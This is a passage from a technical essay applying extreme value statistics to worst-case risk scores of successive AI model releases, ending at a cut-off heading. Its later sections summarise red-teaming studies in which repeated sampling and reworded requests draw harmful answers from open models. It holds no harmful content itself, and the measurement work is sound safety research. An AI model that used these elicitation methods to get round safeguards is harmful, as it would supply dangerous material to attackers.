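Reasoning about the tests may help more. Suppose testers put the same 1,000 unrelated prompts to two successive releases, and each prompt's two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. If the first release's maximum exceeds its 0.95 quantile, the second's does so about 21% of the time. With more prompts, this figure falls towards 5% because, as de Carvalho and Ramos explain, maxima over many pairs become independent if the pairs themselves have χ = 0. Worst-case scores remain dependent as prompts are added only if the very highest scores come from the same prompts in both releases, or if some influence moves all the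 scores of both. The logistic model fits the first situation naturally. An influence common to all scores could produce maxima with either χ = 0 or χ > 0.

### How many bad releases come in a row

A chain of maxima has its own extremal index, which measures how strongly high maxima cluster across releases. Smith (1992) showed how to calculate it for chains whose neighbouring values follow a bivariate extreme value distribution, including the logistic.

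The method uses the logarithm of the converted maximum, log x. On this scale, once the last value is very high, the change d to the next one has a distribution that no longer depends on how high the last value was:

P(change ≤ d) = [1 + exp(−d/α)]^(α − 1)

At extreme levels the chain therefore behaves like a random walk with independent steps. For α = 0.7, the walk steps up 19% of the time (half of χ), and the median step is a drop of about 1.5. The average step is also downward, so the walk eventually leaves the extreme region.

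On the logarithmic scale, the amount by which a maximum exceeds a high level is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The extremal index θ is the probability that a random walk started at this height above the level drops below it at the first step and never returns, which makes the starting maximum the last of its cluster. Smith computed this probability from an integral equation. Smith and Weissman simulated the walks for up to 250 steps, and their roughly six million runs give θ = 0.0604 at α = 0.2. This value agrees with the result of a later algorithm by Hooghiemstra and Meester and corrects Smith's original 0.0616.

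At α = 0.7, θ is 0.581, so high maxima arrive in clusters of 1.7 releases on average. The chance that the next maximum falls below the level is slightly higher than θ, at 1 − χ = 0.62, because some walks dip below the level and return. For 20 releases, the limiting formula with θ = 0.581 gives about a 45% chance of at least one score above 2.57, compared with 64% if the maxima were independent. The expected number of such releases is still one.

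Carl and colleagues tested their estimators on Markov chains built from a Clayton copula, reversed so that it links high values. Their two settings have χ of 0.18 and 0.52, and extremal indices θ of about 0.80 and 0.40. Interpolating between Smith and Weissman's values gives θ near 0.80 and 0.41 for logistic chains with the same χ. The copula's exact formula seems to matter much less here than whether χ is zero, as it is for a Gaussian chain, whose θ is 1.

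The random-walk method fails if the chain can jump directly from a low value to an extreme one. Smith and Weissman give a counterexample from an anonymous referee, in which there is a one-half probability that each new value is the previous one with its sign reversed, and otherwise it is a fresh draw. The value after a very high one is almost never comparably high, but the value two steps later is identical to the high one with probability 1/4. The true extremal index is 3/4, and a calculation based on single steps doesn't account for these repeats. Worst-case scores would follow a similar pattern if a safety fix suppressed a dangerous ability in one release and the next release dropped the fix.

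### Patterns outside the model

Such a fix would also produce negative dependence, which the logistic model cannot represent at any α. If developers respond to an alarming score by training the next model harder against the behaviour, the fitted α will be near 1 and the analyst will see independence. Switching to another bivariate extreme value distribution would not help. Marshall and Olkin (1983) proved in *Domains of Attraction of Multivariate Extreme Value Distributions* that variables with a multivariate extreme value distribution are always associated, a strong form of positive dependence. The Gaussian copula can represent negative dependence. With a correlation of −0.454, its conditional 0.95 quantile after a score of 2.57 falls to 1.23.

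The formula is also symmetric in the two maxima, so the series would have the same distribution if it were run backwards. The model therefore doesn't fit a series that tends to jump suddenly and then decline slowly. Using a single α means assuming the same dependence whether the new release is a minor update, which may share nearly everything with its predecessor, or a model trained from scratch.

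The model is also restricted to one-step memory. In the logistic chain with α = 0.7, χ is 0.38 for neighbours and, by direct calculation from the random walk, 0.20 for maxima two steps apart. The second figure follows from the first, so it cannot be fitted to the data separately. Russell and Huang left an extension to two steps for future work. Smith and Weissman describe one way to do this, applying a single logistic distribution to every run of k + 1 successive maxima. All pairs within a run then have the same χ, and the clusters grow quickly, as Smith and Weissman's values of θ show.

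| α | χ between neighbours | θ, one-step memory | θ, two-step | θ, five-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

At α = 0.7, extending the memory from one step to five raises the average cluster size from 1.7 releases to 3.9. Two analysts who agree on χ for neighbouring releases can therefore differ by more than a factor of two in their estimates of average cluster size. Ning and Bloomfield's hidden-state model also allows longer memory, because the observed maxima need not form a first-order chain even when the hidden state does.

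A chain also has no branches, but a developer may derive several models from one parent. A Markov tree allows branches and treats them as independent given the model at the fork. *One- versus multi-component regular variation and extremes of Markov trees* (2019) extends the random walk to this case. Each path away from an extreme value is a multiplicative random walk, and paths that start along the same branch share the steps on that branch. *Modelling multivariate extreme value distributions via Markov trees* (2022) derives the joint distributions of maxima that arise from such trees, and their tail dependence coefficients.

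Suppose two models have the same parent, and each link from parent to child is logistic with α = 0.7. Then χ is 0.38 between the parent and each child, and 0.20 between the siblings, which are two steps apart. An analyst who treats the three models as a chain ordered by release date, with the same α, would put χ at 0.38 between the siblings and 0.20 between the parent and the younger sibling. The forecast for the younger sibling would then be based on the older sibling's score instead of the parent's. To avoid this error, the analyst has to know which model each release came from.

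## When dependence biases a high quantile and when it only narrows the error bars

The 0.95 quantile of a worst-case score can mean three things. The marginal quantile applies to a typical release, and the conditional quantile applies to the next release given the last score. A regulator approving a series of models may instead want the k-release quantile, the level that the next k scores all stay below with probability 0.95. If maxima are independent, one fitted GEV distribution G gives all three, and the k-release quantile solves G(z)^k = 0.95. If maxima are dependent, the same calculation can be right for one of these quantiles and far off for another.

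The examples below use a stationary logistic chain with α = 0.7 and the running example's GEV as its marginal distribution. In them, the analyst fits the maxima directly, so clustered scores within a release cause no further error.

### A typical release

Fitting a GEV distribution to a series of maxima as if they were independent means maximizing the sum of their log densities. The expected value of this sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the maxima are dependent. In a stationary series, every term has the same expected value, which is largest at the true parameters. If dependence fades between maxima that are further apart in the series, the average log density approaches this expected value as the series grows. The fitted parameters then converge to the true ones, and the fitted quantile converges to the true marginal quantile, 2.57.

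If α were 0, every maximum would equal the first, and a hundred releases would contain no more information than one. Even when the dependence fades, a short series may fall within a run of high or low scores.

The variance of a sum, unlike its expected value, includes the covariances between its terms. Let H be the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true parameters and J the variance of its slope there. The covariance matrix of the estimates is then approximately H⁻¹JH⁻¹, the sandwich formula. If the maxima are independent, J equals H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹, which gives the usual standard errors. Positive dependence normally makes J larger than H, so the usual standard errors are too small.

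In a long run of the example chain, the number of maxima above 2.57 has roughly 2.5 times the variance it would have under independence. Estimating the exceedance rate from this count while assuming independence therefore makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.6. A nominal 90% interval then covers the true rate only about 70% of the time.

The Antarctic temperatures show the same effect. Russell and Huang fitted the series with a linear trend, with and without logistic dependence. Allowing for dependence doubled the width of the 95% interval for the location parameter at the start of the trend, from 5.2 to 10.4 degrees. The estimated warming fell only slightly, from 0.135 to 0.12 degrees a year, but its interval widened enough to include zero. Zhu and colleagues also found a larger standard error for the trend with their Gaussian copula, though they still concluded that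 the annual minima were rising.

An analyst who needs only the marginal quantile can keep a model fitted as if the maxima were independent and correct its standard errors. Northrop's *Loglikelihood Adjustment for Extreme Value Models*, an R package, applies a sandwich correction to extreme value models fitted by other packages. The main alternative is a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive maxima to preserve the dependence within each run, then refits the model to each resample.

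Both corrections are least reliable when dependence is strong. Engberg's *Performance assessment of sandwich and block bootstrap estimators for temporally dependent bivariate extremes* tested them on 1,000 simulated pairs of series for each strength of dependence. Each series had 100 maxima, with a logistic link from one maximum to the next. The simulations estimated the dependence between the two series in a pair, so the results apply to quantiles only by analogy. When dependence over time was weak or moderate, the corrected standard errors were fairly accurate. When it was strong, they were better than the uncorrected ones, but 95% intervals still contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The sandwich estimator improved with much longer series, but a developer with a dozen releases doesn't have that much data.

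### When long blocks can be treated as independent

If the blocks are long enough, even the standard errors need no correction. Neighbouring annual extremes are most obviously dependent when one cold spell runs from one year into the next and produces both extremes. If spells last ten days and can begin at any time, the coldest spell in two years crosses the boundary between the years only about 1% of the time, and longer blocks make this rarer.

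Bücher and Segers (2015), in *Maximum likelihood estimation for the Fréchet distribution*, turned this idea into a theorem. They let both the block length r and the number of blocks k grow, and proved that the estimates behave in the limit as if the maxima were independent. The usual standard errors are then correct too. For the tail index, 1/ξ, the standard error is about 0.78/√k times the true value however strong the serial dependence, which comes to 17% with 20 blocks. The theorem has several conditions:

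- The observations form a strictly stationary series, and their rescaled maximum converges to a heavy-tailed (Fréchet) distribution.
- Stretches of the series that are one block apart are nearly independent. Let c(r) be the largest possible difference between P(A and B) and P(A)P(B), where A depends on the series up to some time and B on the series from r steps later. Then k^(1+ω) · c(r) must tend to 0 for some positive ω.
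- Even the smallest of the k maxima grows without limit, and certain moments of the rescaled maximum stay bounded.
- The error from using the limiting distribution at a finite block length shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

The condition on c(r) requires long blocks. If c(r) falls in proportion to 1/r, for example, each block must eventually contain more observations than there are blocks. Bücher and Segers concede that the last condition may be hard to verify for many common time series models.

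Their theorem does not cover the running example, because its tail is bounded. Carl and colleagues extended the result to return levels and to every GEV distribution with a shape above −1/2. The extension restricts dependence only among observations above a high level. It also requires the maximum of m dependent observations to have nearly the same distribution as the maximum of θm independent ones, with the difference between the two distributions vanishing faster than 1/k.

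In their simulations, the method worked with surprisingly few blocks. With 12 blocks of 30 strongly dependent observations, Bayesian 95% intervals for a return level covered the true level 93% or 94% of the time in three models. Conventional symmetric intervals covered it only 76% to 87% of the time, but asymmetric intervals from the same fits reached 89% to 96%, so most of the shortfall came from the normal approximation behind the symmetric intervals. Adding more blocks without lengthening them could reduce coverage. In one model, coverage for the shape parameter fell from 95% with 12 blocks of 30 observations to 62% with 360 such blocks, because the intervals narrowed around a slightly wrong value.

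Dependence that fades slowly causes more problems. Rust (2009), in *The effect of long-range dependence on modelling extremes*, compared simulated series with no dependence, short-range dependence and long-range dependence. Short-range dependence caused few problems. With long-range dependence, standard procedures severely underestimated the uncertainty of the parameters, which makes return levels look more precise than they are. The theorem of Bücher and Segers allows some forms of long-range dependence, but it is a limit result and does not show whether a given block length is sufficient. In the Antarctic data, successive minima still had a correlation of about 0.46 with blocks of a full year.

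Carl and colleagues suggest lengthening the blocks until the autocorrelations of the maxima fall inside the 95% band for independent data. With 20 maxima, this band runs from about −0.44 to 0.44, so a correlation as strong as the Antarctic one would barely be detectable.

These theorems do not justify treating model releases as independent, however many attempts the testers make. Most days of one year are well separated in time from most days of the next, and longer years would increase the separation. But when testers put the same prompts to two releases, each score in one block may depend directly on its counterpart in the other. Adding prompts lengthens both blocks without separating them. The maxima can still become independent for another reason, such as χ = 0 for each pair of scores, but that would need separate evidence.

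### The next release

The independence fit gives the wrong quantile for the next release, even if the series is long enough to determine every parameter exactly. It returns 2.57 whatever the last score was. That is 0.54 too high after a median score, 0.88 too low after a score at the 95th percentile, and almost 3 too low after a score at the 99.9th.

These errors balance out across the series, so 5% of releases exceed 2.57, as intended, but the exceedances cluster after high scores. The marginal and conditional quantiles are equal after a score of about 1.4. After a higher score, the next one exceeds 2.57 about 17% of the time, compared with 1.8% otherwise. About 71% of exceedances therefore come directly after the worst fifth of scores. A developer who sets a fixed safety margin from the marginal quantile will be too cautious after most releases and not nearly cautious enough after one with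 a very high score.

In the Antarctic series, Russell and Huang estimated the temperature that the 1994 minimum had a 5% chance of falling below. Their best model with dependence gave −18.9 °C, and their best model without it gave −22.0 °C. These figures estimate different quantities, so the three-degree gap does not measure the bias from ignoring dependence. Putting the dependent model's median parameters into the ordinary GEV quantile formula gives a marginal quantile for 1994 of about −24 °C, which is colder than the independence estimate. The model's conditional quantile is milder because it takes account of the 1993 minimum. The 95% intervals are also wide, from −22.8 to −15.8 °C for the dependent model and from −26.8 to −18.5 °C for the independent one. For the Soviet Arctic station, where the estimated dependence was weaker, the two estimates differed by only half a degree.

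### Russell and Huang's simulation

Russell and Huang also tested the two approaches on artificial data, for which they knew the true quantile. They generated 400 series of 100 maxima from each of three processes, all with the GEV distribution of the running example:

- independent maxima
- a first-order Markov chain with logistic dependence and α = 0.7
- a moving average of normally distributed noise, X_t = W_t + 0.45W_(t−1) + 0.075W_(t−2), converted to the GEV scale

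The moving average has a correlation of about 0.42 between neighbours and 0.06 at a lag of two. It has no tail dependence, so it tests how the logistic model performs when its assumptions are wrong. Russell and Huang fitted both the Markov model and the independence model to every series by Bayesian methods. For each fit they computed a 90% interval for the 0.95 quantile of the next maximum, then counted how often these intervals contained the true value.

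| Data | Coverage, Markov model | Coverage, independence model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 86.5% | 90.8% |
| Logistic Markov chain | 83.8% | 31.4% |
| Moving average | 83.4% | 42.1% |

With 400 series, the sampling error of a coverage rate near 90% is about 1.5 percentage points, so the Markov model fell short of its nominal 90% on all three kinds of data, including data generated by its own process. It did almost as well on the moving average as on the logistic chain, which is encouraging because the true form of dependence is unknown in practice. Russell and Huang conclude that using the Markov model is less risky when an analyst is unsure whether dependence is present.

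Most of the failure behind the 31.4% figure would remain even if the independence model estimated the marginal quantile without error. Russell and Huang's target was the conditional quantile, which is the same as the marginal quantile for independent data. For the other two processes, it changes with the last score, which the independence model cannot use. Suppose the model estimated the marginal quantile perfectly, at 2.57, with an interval of half a unit on either side, a plausible width for 100 maxima. On data from the logistic chain, this interval would contain the true conditional quantile only when the last score was between about the 53rd and 91st percentiles, which happens about 37% of the time.

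The simulation is good evidence against using an independence fit to predict the next maximum, but it doesn't estimate how well the same fit would cover the marginal quantile. The exceedance counts above suggest coverage nearer 70%, which is still poor for a 90% interval but much better than 31.4%. For a regulator who wants one threshold for many releases, this table doesn't show that the independence estimate is biased.

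### The worst of the next k releases

Engineers who design a dam or a sea wall care about the worst event in its lifetime. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, proposed reporting a high quantile of the maximum over this design life. For AI models, the equivalent of a design life is the number of releases a policy has to cover.

For two releases the logistic model gives a simple formula. Both converted maxima stay below x with probability exp(−2^α/x), and G(z) = exp(−1/x), so

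P(both maxima ≤ z) = G(z)^(2^α)

If the two releases were independent, the chance that both stay below z would be G(z)². With α = 0.7 the exponent is 1.62 instead of 2, so at z = 2.57 that chance is 0.95^1.62, or 92.0%. The chance of at least one exceedance is 8.0%, compared with 9.75% under independence. For three or more releases, the Markov chain needs numerical integration, and the difference from independence grows.

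| Number of releases | Chance that at least one exceeds 2.57, independent | Same, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 16% |

Under positive dependence, exceedances tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of at least one without changing their expected number. Assuming independence therefore makes the estimate too high. The 0.95 quantile for the worst of two releases is 2.92, but the independence calculation gives 3.07. Negative dependence would make the estimate too low, but hardly by a serious amount, because at this level the chance of an exceedance in two releases cannot be more than 10%, the sum of the separate chances.

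When there are many releases, the extremal index θ simplifies the calculation. *Modeling All Exceedances Above a Threshold Using an Extremal Dependence Structure* (2008), a paper on river floods, approximates the distribution of the maximum by F(y)^(nθ) and solves for the required quantile. The same approximation works for a chain of block maxima, with G in place of F and the number of releases in place of n. With θ = 0.581, the 0.95 quantile for the worst of 20 releases is about 4.2, compared with 4.5 if the releases are assumed independent.

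The return period does not show this effect. In the example chain, the average gap between exceedances of 2.57 is 20 releases, the same as under independence. But 40% of the gaps last only one release, so the rest must average about 33. Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015), in *One hundred years of return period*, warn that under dependence the return period may be an incomplete guide to the probability of failure, and propose an equivalent return period tied to that probability. In the two-release example, independent maxima would need a return period of 24.5 releases, instead of 20, to have the same 8.0% chance of an exceedance.

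All of these figures assume that the last score is unknown. When it is known, assuming independence can make the estimate too high or too low, as it does for a single release. After a score of 2.57, the next release alone has a 21% chance of exceeding that level, more than double the 9.75% chance that independence gives for at least one of the next two releases. After a median score, the chance that at least one of the next two exceeds the same level is below 7%. A policy that covers the next several models should therefore start from the latest score, if there is one, and calculate forward through the fitted chain.

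| Question | Error from assuming independence, if dependence is positive | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What level will a typical release stay below? | No lasting bias in a stationary series, but the intervals are too narrow | Sandwich or block-bootstrap standard errors, or a model that includes the dependence |
| What level will the next release stay below, given the last score? | Too high after an ordinary score, too low after an extreme one | The conditional quantile from a dependence model |
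| What level will the worst of the next k releases stay below, if the last score is unknown? | Too high | The joint distribution of the k maxima, or G(z)^(θk) when k is large |
| What level will the worst of the next k releases stay below, given the last score? | Too high after an ordinary score, too low after a sufficiently extreme one | Calculation or simulation forward from the last score |

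## Whether language-model risk scores have the tails the theory assumes

All of these remedies assume that a release's worst-case score follows a GEV distribution. The limit theorem supports this assumption only if the scores within a release have a regular upper tail. Hydrologists have had decades to check that condition for floods, but for language models most of the evidence comes from four papers published in 2025 and 2026. These papers study the scores of one model at a time and do not cover current frontier models.

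### A straight line through the ten highest scores

A single reply either shows an unwanted behaviour or doesn't, so a test without failures yields a column of zeros and no tail to study. Jones and colleagues avoid this by working with each query's elicitation probability p, which is often above zero even when the model almost always refuses. They convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, 0.01 becomes −1.53, 0.5 becomes 0.37 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. ψ increases without limit as p approaches 1.

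Their forecast assumes that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = b − aψ

To find a and b, they take the ten highest scores in an evaluation of m queries. They assume that a share 1/(m + 1) of queries exceeds the highest score, 2/(m + 1) exceeds the second highest, and so on, and fit the line by least squares. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast for the worst of n queries, (log n + b)/a. Suppose a = 5 and the one-in-1,000 query has ψ = −1.5, or p = 0.011. The one-in-100,000 query then has ψ = −1.5 + log(100)/5 = −0.58, or p = 0.17.

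If the line is exact, the maximum of n independent scores follows a Gumbel distribution, the GEV distribution with ξ = 0. Its scale σ is 1/a, and its location μ is the forecast itself. The location is a low quantile for a maximum, so the worst query would exceed even a perfect forecast 63% of the time. A decision-maker who wants the 0.95 quantile has to add 2.97σ, which raises the forecast probability in the example from 0.17 to 0.37. (If similar prompts form clusters, θn replaces n.)

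Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument for expecting ξ = 0. They argue that searching more queries for the worst one resembles training a model for longer, and that training losses tend to follow power laws. Extreme value theory alone also allows a bounded or heavy tail.

The evidence for the method is therefore empirical. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of ten chemical and nine biological topics, meant to draw out dangerous information. They measured the probability that two Claude models and their base versions would produce one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error in the base-10 logarithm of the probability was 1.7, a factor of about 50. For a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, it was 2.4, a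 factor of about 250.

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude for evaluations of 100 queries to 1.3 for evaluations of 1,000. When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

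The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal ones. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method should be too low half the time. A forecast using the exact value of μ would be too low 63% of the time, and the straight-line forecasts' upward bias is larger by that standard. Overestimating is the better error for a safety forecast.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring real harm, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those with a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts had an average log error of 0.17, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 from assuming that the maximum would not rise above its value in the evaluation. However, the forecasts extended to at most 10,000 queries.

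The conditions were favourable in all of these tests. Evaluation and deployment queries were independent draws from the same generator, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluations. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users whose queries change over time.

### Three sources of forecast error

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum traced part of the error in such forecasts to noise in the ranks. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but it may be a one-in-500 or a one-in-5,000 score. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and it tends to make the line too steep. The forecast is on average 0.79σ higher than the actual worst score when the tail is perfectly straight, the line is fitted to ten scores, and the deployment is ten times larger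 than the evaluation. This probably accounts for some of the upward bias that Jones and colleagues found.

Curvature of the tail adds an error that depends on the model. The line overshoots if the tail is lighter than exponential and falls short if it is heavier.

The most dangerous error comes from rare kinds of input. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is of a kind the model handles very badly. An evaluation of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 10,000 will almost certainly contain some. If the evaluation contains none, the fitted line describes only the common prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. Fitting a better curve would not help if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

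Schwarzer and Niekum found forecasts that were too low for real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using a risk score based on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. When the evaluation had 44 prompts, the forecast for every model was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend by model size.

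This test was harsher than the one by Jones and colleagues in two ways. Real prompts vary more than the output of one generator, so they can include more rare kinds of prompt. The ten highest of 44 scores also make up nearly a quarter of the sample, so they can hardly count as a tail.

Forecasts went from too low to too high as evaluations grew. For a similar offensive-word score on one of the models, Schwarzer and Niekum simulated evaluations of 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 prompts, each with a deployment ten times larger. The mean errors were −2.5, +0.4 and +3.4 times the local scale of the tail, respectively. They attribute the high forecasts to scores approaching an upper limit somewhere beyond the evaluation data, while the line continues past it. A uniform distribution, which has such a limit, produced the same kind of error, but a check with different evaluation sizes was inconclusive.

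Schwarzer and Niekum then changed the models instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and fine-tuned the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set. Two of their settings deliberately included rare, high-risk inputs. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 8. In the other, an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, and the squared error fell by a factor of 14.

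The results on the toxic prompts were more modest. In the first runs, training damaged the models so badly that most sampled replies consisted of asterisks. Gentler training that kept the models close to their original behaviour reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

Training can change the shape of the tail. An analyst who fits one shape ξ to all the releases therefore assumes that no developer changed it between releases, even by accident.

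### Repeated sampling and reworded requests

Few evaluations measure probabilities small enough for this kind of extrapolation. Ordinary tests can miss a great deal. The jump that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B also appeared in the four other models they tested. The table gives the share of their 313 requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Single most predictable answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
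|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking of models can change with the number of samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and less safe after that. A common correction factor is therefore not enough to compare two releases that underwent different numbers of attempts, because the adjustment for unequal blocks depends on σ and ξ, which may differ between releases.

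Angell and colleagues also tried to predict the worst query in a new set. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, which gave 7,725 paraphrases, and estimated the probability that each would draw a harmful answer. They then divided the paraphrases at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation paraphrases with a probability of at most τ, the forecast chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

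1 − F(τ)^n

The forecasts matched the deployment set well, but F is the observed distribution, so the match is not evidence for a GEV tail. F equals 1 above the highest evaluation value, so the formula assigns zero probability to anything worse.

The random split also made the task easier. The chance that all 25 versions of a request land in the deployment set is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500. So almost every request in the deployment set had other versions in the evaluation set, and the forecast was for new wordings of familiar requests. This is still a meaningful test, since rewording often changed the probability by orders of magnitude. Testing forecasts for new requests would require keeping all versions of each request on the same side of the split.

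The independence formula still holds despite the split as long as the n queries are drawn at random from the whole collection, because random draws are independent even if the collection contains many near-copies. The formula fails if related queries arrive together. Suppose each of the 309 requests has 25 versions, three of the requests are dangerous, and ten versions of each dangerous request exceed τ. For 100 paraphrases drawn at random, the chance of at least one exceedance is about 32%. If the 100 queries are instead all the versions of four random requests, the chance is about 4%.

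There is also less evidence than the number of paraphrases suggests, because the roughly 2,300 paraphrases in the evaluation set came from only about 309 requests.

### Scores with a ceiling

Many risk scores can't exceed a fixed maximum, usually 1. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how this can distort an estimate of tail shape. Four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts from a toxicity test, and a classifier called Detoxify rated every completion between 0 and 1. Zhou took the scores above a high threshold and fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts y by which they exceeded it:

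P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

In theory, the shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution of the maximum, although σ differs.

For the highest 5% of scores, the estimated shape parameters ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean an extremely heavy tail. For the highest 1% of one model's scores, the estimate was −1.01, which would mean an abrupt upper limit. Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. On this scale, the estimates for the highest 1% were between −0.18 and 0 for all four models, and a goodness-of-fit test no longer rejected the distribution.

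A short calculation shows how one tail can produce both false shapes. Suppose the logit has an exponential tail with scale 1, so its shape is 0. The original score then satisfies

P(score > s) = C(1/s − 1)

for some constant C. When s is small, this is close to C/s, a heavy tail with shape 1. When s is near 1, it is close to C(1 − s), a bounded tail with shape −1. Most Detoxify scores in Zhou's data were tiny, with a mean of about 0.003 for one model, so an analyst who raises the threshold passes from one regime to the other.

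A continuous score with a ceiling can therefore satisfy the limit theorem, but a shape of −1 is too low for the usual standard errors and for the theorem of Carl and colleagues on return levels, which both require a shape above −1/2. Fitting on the logit scale avoids this problem. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so the worst prompt stays the same and quantiles convert directly between scales. If the 0.95 quantile of the maximum is 3 on the logit scale, it is 0.953 on the original scale. The transformation also leaves the logistic parameter α and the extremal index θ unchanged.

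A logit transformation cannot remove a ceiling below 1, however. For two of Zhou's four models, the 95% interval for the shape parameter lay entirely below zero even after the transformation. Zhou quotes three quite different toxic completions that all scored between 0.995 and 0.998. Schwarzer and Niekum also saw signs of an upper limit in Detoxify scores after a double-log transformation. The classifier may be unable to distinguish bad text from worse near the top of its range. A forecast of a higher maximum would then be wrong about the score, although the harm could still increase.

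### How much data a shape estimate needs

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared one model with a copy whose inputs contained added random noise. The estimated shapes were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Only 100 scores lay above the pilot's threshold, and with shapes near 0.8 the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, so the pilot's result was well within the noise. (Both comparisons used the original scale, so the shapes themselves were distorted too.)

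Zhou derives a minimum sample size from the standard error of the shape. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two models with a 5% significance test, each model needs at least

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

scores above the threshold. For Δ = 0.10 and ξ near 0, this is about 1,570, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Zhou's own rule for declaring a difference is stricter, and in simulations with about this many scores it detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time.

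A difference of 0.10 in the shape parameter matters, especially for quantiles far above 0.95. A developer with a dozen releases has only a dozen maxima, too few to estimate the shape this precisely. A useful estimate has to use the many scores within each release.

Even with 30,000 prompts, the choice of threshold can create a false finding. Zhou compared the models on the logit scale at five thresholds. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, two models appeared to differ in shape by 0.139, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. No pair passed the tests at the other four thresholds. Zhou found no reliable difference in shape between any two models, but only one pair was similar enough in other respects for a fair comparison.

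An unbounded score can still have an irregular tail. Zhou also scored each completion by how improbable its text was under another model, which has no upper limit, and the generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model. The highest-scoring completions included stray code, boilerplate and leftover formatting. A single smooth curve is unlikely to fit such a mixture, and a small sample may miss some of its components.

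### Grades and ties

Graded scores are a more serious problem than continuous scores with a ceiling. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives each answer one of five grades, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of the top grade. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that the maximum is still below the top grade is about 90%, but after 100,000 it is less than 0.01%. With more attempts, the maximum settles on a single value, which is the case that the limit theorem excludes. No transformation of the scores can fix this, because tied scores stay tied.

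A better choice is to record the probability that a reply to a given prompt gets a high grade, as Jones and colleagues do with elicitation probabilities, and take the maximum of those probabilities. The probability is continuous, but an estimate from 100 replies can only be a multiple of 0.01. The estimates are also noisy, and the maximum tends to select one that is too high by chance. If each of 10,000 prompts has a true probability of 0.01 and testers sample 100 replies to each, the highest estimate will usually be 0.06 or 0.07. Testers can avoid most of this bias by drawing a large new sample for the prompts with the highest estimates and using only the new replies to estimate their probabilities.

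Ties at the ceiling can also be mistaken for dependence between releases. If early releases score below the ceiling and every later one reaches it, the later maxima are all equal, as they would be in the logistic model with α near 0. The scale alone may produce these ties, even if the underlying risk still changes from one release to the next. An analyst can treat a maximum at the ceiling c as censored, so that it contributes the probability 1 − G(c) to the likelihood instead of a density. This works only if enough maxima lie below the ceiling to estimate G. Once every new release reaches the ceiling, new scores add no information about the tail, and a harder test starts a new series on a different scale.

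## What dangerous-capability evaluations record from one release to the next

A block-maxima analysis of AI models would need one worst-case score from each of many releases, measured on a graded scale with the same tests and the same number of attempts. The published record meets none of these requirements, and nobody appears to have published a GEV or Markov fit to worst-case scores across releases. The nearest work, *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024), concerns how long machine-learning algorithms take to converge in the worst case.

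### Scores for successive Claude models

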